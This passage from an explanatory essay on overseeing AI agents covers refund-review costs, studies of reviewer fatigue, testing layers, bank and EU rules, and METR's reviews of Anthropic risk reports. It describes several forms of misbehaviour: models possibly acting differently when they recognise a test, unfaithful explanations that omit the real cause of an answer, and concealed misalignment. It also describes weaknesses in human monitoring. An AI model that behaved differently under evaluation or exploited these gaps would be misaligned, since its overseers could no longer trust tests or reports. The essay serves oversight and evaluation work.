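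Volume affects which method is better because somebody has to write the state check. The formula leaves out that one-time cost and multiplies the other costs and savings of both methods equally, so volume doesn't change its result. If writing the check costs $5,000 and the check saves about $0.96 per refund, the shop recovers the expense after about 5,200 refunds. A business that negotiates five leases a year would never recover it.

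The shop may be able to run the program before payment, rather than choosing between a person who checks beforehand and a program that checks afterwards. The program would then prevent all 180 mistakes it finds, and the shop would gain $13,900. Only the checks that depend on later information, such as a corrected delivery date, would have to wait.

It can also check some refunds differently from others. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 go to foreign accounts, where a mistake costs $5,000 and can't be reversed, while a mistake on any of the rest costs the usual $80. Reading every reason would gain about $7,300 overall, and checking everything afterwards about $9,300. Reading the reasons for the 300 and checking the rest afterwards would gain about $26,700. Many companies may have a similar mix. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its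 programming interface were irreversible, although Claude classified the actions and Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers' systems did.

### How well people review at volume

The figure of 60% for human reviewers may be far too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands during a coding session. The researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

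People added almost nothing to the automated check. They caught only six commands that it had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. But Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad approval couldn't harm anything they cared about, so a shop's employees might be more careful with the shop's money.

If they weren't, a mistake would have to cost more before reading every reason paid for itself. The threshold rises from $167 at a detection rate of 60% to about $735 at 13.6% and $2,000 at 5%.

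Reviewers do better when they have more information, at least when problems are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each use one of four displays to approve or reject 12 actions by an agent, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe actions looked harmless in isolation, such as sending an approved auditor a file to which an earlier step had added forbidden data.

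| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

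Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Showing them the exact details of the action lowered unsafe approvals by 11.7 percentage points, and adding the user's instructions and the log lowered them by another 10.8. The further gain from organising the facts around the consequence could be due to chance. Reviewers with the full log also rejected 12.5% of legitimate actions, which the refund calculation leaves out. If the shop's employees rejected the same share of valid refunds, they would turn away about 1,225 customers a month to stop 120 bad payments.

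These volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, even with the shortest description. They made only a dozen decisions, and half the actions they saw were unsafe, which gave them reason to stay alert. Reviewers at a shop where 98% of refunds are correct would be in a position much closer to the testers'.

Records of real code reviews also suggest that scrutiny declines over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in those projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the study didn't measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved, it was reasonable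 to approve more of their work with fewer comments.

Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

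Giving people more time and a fuller account of an agent's process doesn't necessarily help them catch its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company check finished research tasks, spending about five to nine minutes on each. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 15 of 23 when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. In other experiments, persuasive explanations similarly led people to accept bad advice.

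The groups were tiny and the tasks differed between displays, so the size of this gap is uncertain. In a later experiment with another 12 people, a display based on requirements and assumptions helped them find errors faster but not noticeably more often, and they were more confident when they missed one. For a refund, such a display would first list what must be true, such as that the parcel arrived within 30 days and that the shop hasn't already paid, with the record that supports each point, and then show the agent's argument.

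People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Users may just have less reason to reject single commands, since most are harmless. Still, a shop would probably benefit more from having an employee spend an afternoon working on the agent's refund instructions than approving 200 refunds.

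Sending human reviewers more cases can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which reviewers tire, but does not test it on people. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 refunds a day, and a program flags the 100 riskiest refunds, which contain 12 of the mistakes. A reviewer who checks only those 100 and catches 60% of the mistakes in them stops about seven. If the same reviewer checks all 1,000 and catches 10% of the mistakes, they stop two.

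*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Low-risk, reversible actions can go through automatically, while people review the irreversible and unusual ones. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a similar system before Anthropic's automated check existed, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and a person reviewed anything sensitive.

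*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends planting known errors among the cases that reviewers see. The shop can then measure what share of mistakes its employees catch and use that number in the cost formula instead of the example's assumed 60%. It should plant errors rarely, or reviewers will be more alert during the test than on an ordinary day.

### Layers of testing

Teams that test agents usually check outcomes, actions and reasoning, but not all three on every run. The guide *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* recommends starting with end-to-end success. The tester treats the agent as a black box, writes a precise rule for success on each task and counts how often the agent meets it. For an agent that issues refunds, the tester checks whether the right customers got the right amounts.

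The next step is to find out why the runs failed. For each failed run, the tester records the last step that went well and the first that went wrong, then counts the combinations in a table. Suppose 40 test refunds fail, and in 25 of them the agent opened the right order but then mistook the purchase date for the delivery date. The shop should fix that step before it rewrites anything else. The tester records the first error because it often causes later ones. An agent with the wrong date will also miscount the days and write a false reason.

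For each tool call, the guide suggests separately checking the tool's name, the details the agent supplied, the tool's reply and the resulting state. The refund agent might call the right payment tool with the wrong order number, or it might overlook an error message. The tester should also check that the agent had permission, because a payment can go through without errors even if the customer never agreed to it.

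*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), by two Google engineers, explains that an end-to-end score isn't enough for this work because a team can change its agent, see the score move by a few points and not know what caused it. The engineers add small tests of single behaviours, such as whether the agent runs a validation tool before it declares a job complete. These tests can be strict when a task has only one good solution, but the engineers advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tools on complex tasks. They also prefer tracking pass rates over many runs to blocking a change after one failure, because agents vary from run to run.

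This order reduces the work of diagnosis. If the agent fails 2% of the time, the shop examines the steps of 200 refunds instead of 10,000. But the shop would never examine a run that passed for a bad reason, so somebody also has to read transcripts that no check has flagged.

Anthropic's testing guide recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week, but warns that reviewers tire and their coverage is uneven. Reading 100 random transcripts at $2 each would cost the shop $200. If 2% of refunds were wrong, the sample would contain at least one mistake about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But 100 transcripts are too few to measure the error rate well, because even if none contained a mistake, the true rate could still be about 3%.

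The sample is more useful for finding faults the other checks can't detect. If the agent cites its "loyal customer" rule in one refund out of 20, a reader of 100 transcripts will almost certainly see it, even if all of those customers were owed the money. The shop can then write a test in which a loyal customer asks for a refund 90 days after delivery, and run it automatically whenever the agent changes.

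## What regulators and auditors ask for

Since 2011, US supervisors have asked banks that use statistical models, for example to decide who gets a loan, to examine both how each model was built and how its predictions compared with what happened.

In April 2026, three bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, jointly issued the current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it replaces the 2011 version, SR 11-7.

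The new guidance keeps both conceptual soundness reviews and outcomes analysis. A conceptual soundness review examines a model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' testing. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Banks should also keep monitoring a model as their products, customers and markets change.

### Two checks on a credit-scoring model

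Suppose a bank's model uses income, debts and missed payments to estimate how likely an applicant is to default within two years. Someone reviewing the model's conceptual soundness would ask why the developers chose those inputs and where they got their data. The reviewer might find that all the data came from years of low unemployment, or that it covered only people the bank had already accepted. A reviewer can find either problem before the bank uses the model to make any loans.

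Outcomes analysis has to wait. Two years later, the bank looks at 1,000 borrowers to whom the model gave a 2% chance of default. It expected about 20 defaults and finds 45. To see whether bad luck could explain this, an analyst divides the excess by the standard deviation, which measures how much such a count usually varies by chance:

$$\frac{45 - 20}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}} \approx 5.6$$

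Borrowers don't default independently, because one factory closure can put hundreds of them out of work. The 45 defaults might therefore reflect a bad year rather than a flaw in the model, even though a result more than three standard deviations too high would be very unlikely if the model were right and defaults were independent. The design review helps to settle this by showing which years of data the developers used. If they used only good years, the model will probably fail again in the next recession.

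Outcomes analysis can't cover applicants a bank refused, since nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. Design reviewers can at least ask how the developers dealt with that gap. But a sensible design can still predict badly, which is also why medicine relies on trials. When a model's design depends heavily on expert judgment, the Federal Reserve and its partners recommend outcomes analysis as a check on that judgment. They also warn that a sound, accurate model becomes risky when someone uses it for the wrong purpose, as a bank would if it scored mortgages with a model built for car loans.

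The guidance doesn't bind banks. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The agencies accept that studying a model's theory isn't always practical. In those cases they suggest comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures, which estimate how a model arrives at its outputs. The kidney-disease simulation is a reason to be cautious with such measures, because they made a good model look medically absurd.

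### What conceptual soundness would mean for an agent

Conceptual soundness concerns a model's design, not any explanations it generates. Most credit-scoring models don't generate explanations. A bank could read 1,000 explanations from a loan agent and find them all convincing without having reviewed the agent's conceptual soundness.

Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons, at least on request. The official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

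A lender that uses a simple scorecard can calculate its main reasons for refusing an applicant. If the applicant lost 40 points for missed payments and 10 for a short time in the job, the missed payments were the main reason. A language model's explanation isn't guaranteed to give the real reasons. In tests where models were given hints, they often left out the hint that had changed their answer, so a lender shouldn't copy an agent's explanation into a refusal letter without testing it.

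For now, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, describing both as "novel and rapidly evolving", and tell banks to use their existing risk management to decide what controls such systems need. An article in American Banker criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. In April the OCC said that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information, a formal call for comments, on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI.

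One sensible answer would be to begin with the parts of an agent that somebody did design. For the refund agent, a reviewer could ask:

- whether the 30-day rule in its instructions matches the shop's written policy
- where the delivery date comes from, and how often couriers enter it wrongly
- what the agent should do when the record has no date
- which limits the payment tool enforces, whatever the agent decides

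The question about couriers could uncover the false delivery date before any customer complained. But the design review wouldn't uncover the "loyal customer" rule, because that rule arose in the model without anyone designing it.

The model itself is the hard part, because nobody chose its assumptions one by one and the shop bought it from a developer that may not disclose its training data. Banks already have a similar problem with models they buy. The Federal Reserve and its partners acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still want the bank to understand the model's design and development data and to keep checking its results.

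Experiments could fill part of the gap. The shop could submit the same claim under different surnames, or with and without a note about the customer's online followers, and see which changes alter the decision. This is close to asking which inputs a credit model uses. It doesn't depend on the agent's account of its reasoning, but someone must first think to test a factor such as the surname.

### The EU AI Act

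The European Union's AI Act puts its most detailed duties on high-risk uses, which include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. Refunds are not on the list, so most of these duties would apply to a bank's loan agent but not to the shop's agent.

| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 19 and 26 | The system records events automatically, and its developer and the organisation using it keep the logs they control for at least six months | Recorded actions |
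| 13 | The organisation using the system can interpret its output, and gets instructions that describe its abilities and limits | Design and reasons |
| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | Human control |
| 15 | The system is appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and its instructions state how accurate it is | Outcomes |
| 86 | People whom a decision seriously affects can get an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Reasons |

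Article 15 deals most directly with outcomes. It sets no pass mark, but it requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life. An agent's success rate on single attempts doesn't measure this consistency, so a bank should ask the developer for pass^k as well.

Under Article 86, the organisation that made the decision has to explain it. A bank doesn't have to hand over its agent's chain of thought, and doing so might not be enough. The article's purpose is similar to that of the moral argument for giving people reasons they can contest.

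The EU's Court of Justice had already dealt with a similar right under data-protection law. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

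An explanation in that form is useful because the bank can test it. If a loan agent's explanation for a refusal is one missed payment, the bank can remove the missed payment and run the application again. It should repeat the test perhaps 20 times, since agents vary from run to run. If the agent keeps refusing, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

Article 14 is harder to classify. It requires that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, given how rarely Anthropic's testers rejected a clearly dangerous command. A bank could meet the letter of Article 14 even if its reviewers almost never used their power to overrule the agent.

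The duties in Articles 12 to 15, 19 and 26 of the Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

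### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Companies that build advanced AI have begun to publish arguments that the risk of a catastrophe is low and to let outsiders examine those arguments, because nobody can judge this risk by waiting to count outcomes, as a bank can with loan defaults after two years.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers risks including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers don't want. The report argues, first, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and, second, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Its third claim is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current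 ones, and tests of their behaviour. The fourth claim is that if some problem does remain, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

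So METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion without accepting much of the argument for it. This is like the manager who finds that the refund agent paid the right customer for a poor reason, and it matters for the same reason, which is the next case. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries, if able}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it, if it tries})$$

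Multiplying invented values of 1%, 10% and 50% gives 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe, instead of 1%, and nothing else changes, the result is 2.5%, or 50 times as high. An assurance based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, whereas good evidence about safeguards might still apply to later models.

METR also gave some weight to outcomes in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the reviewers' confidence came from the weeks the model had already been in public use without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious trouble but weak evidence against a rare disaster.

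METR and Anthropic mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's behaviour tests were. METR thought the model might have behaved differently because it recognised it was being tested, and pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

Tests can also become too easy to be useful. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Claude had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The company therefore based its judgment of the model's capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Experts who use a model daily may know it well, but 16 opinions from inside the company are weak evidence for a conclusion that outsiders have to trust.

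How much an auditor can check depends on access. The October review, which METR called "relatively lightweight", relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers with only that access can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but they have to take many of the premises on trust. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

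Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could cut only non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made any cuts. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but this time it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

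Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for conventional audits. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests. An AI auditor still has to decide what to measure, whereas a bank examiner can look up how many borrowers defaulted.

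### The auditors promised in Washington

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced these:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
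|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's description of the job, "to monitor model safety", but the announcement doesn't specify what the auditors must examine. Audits could differ greatly depending on whether the auditor tests the models, reads transcripts or reviews the company's own argument that the models are safe.

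The commitment on internal controls is more specific. Companies are to monitor their models' alignment in critical areas so that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This concerns what the models do, and an auditor could check much of it from logs of their actions. But the commitment describes the companies' controls, and the White House did not tell the auditors to examine those logs.

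The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The bank agencies define a useful reviewer more clearly, asking for "effective challenge" from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. An AI company could hire an auditor by 31 December and still restrict it to the company's own report and keep a veto over what it publishes, as Anthropic did with METR's October review.
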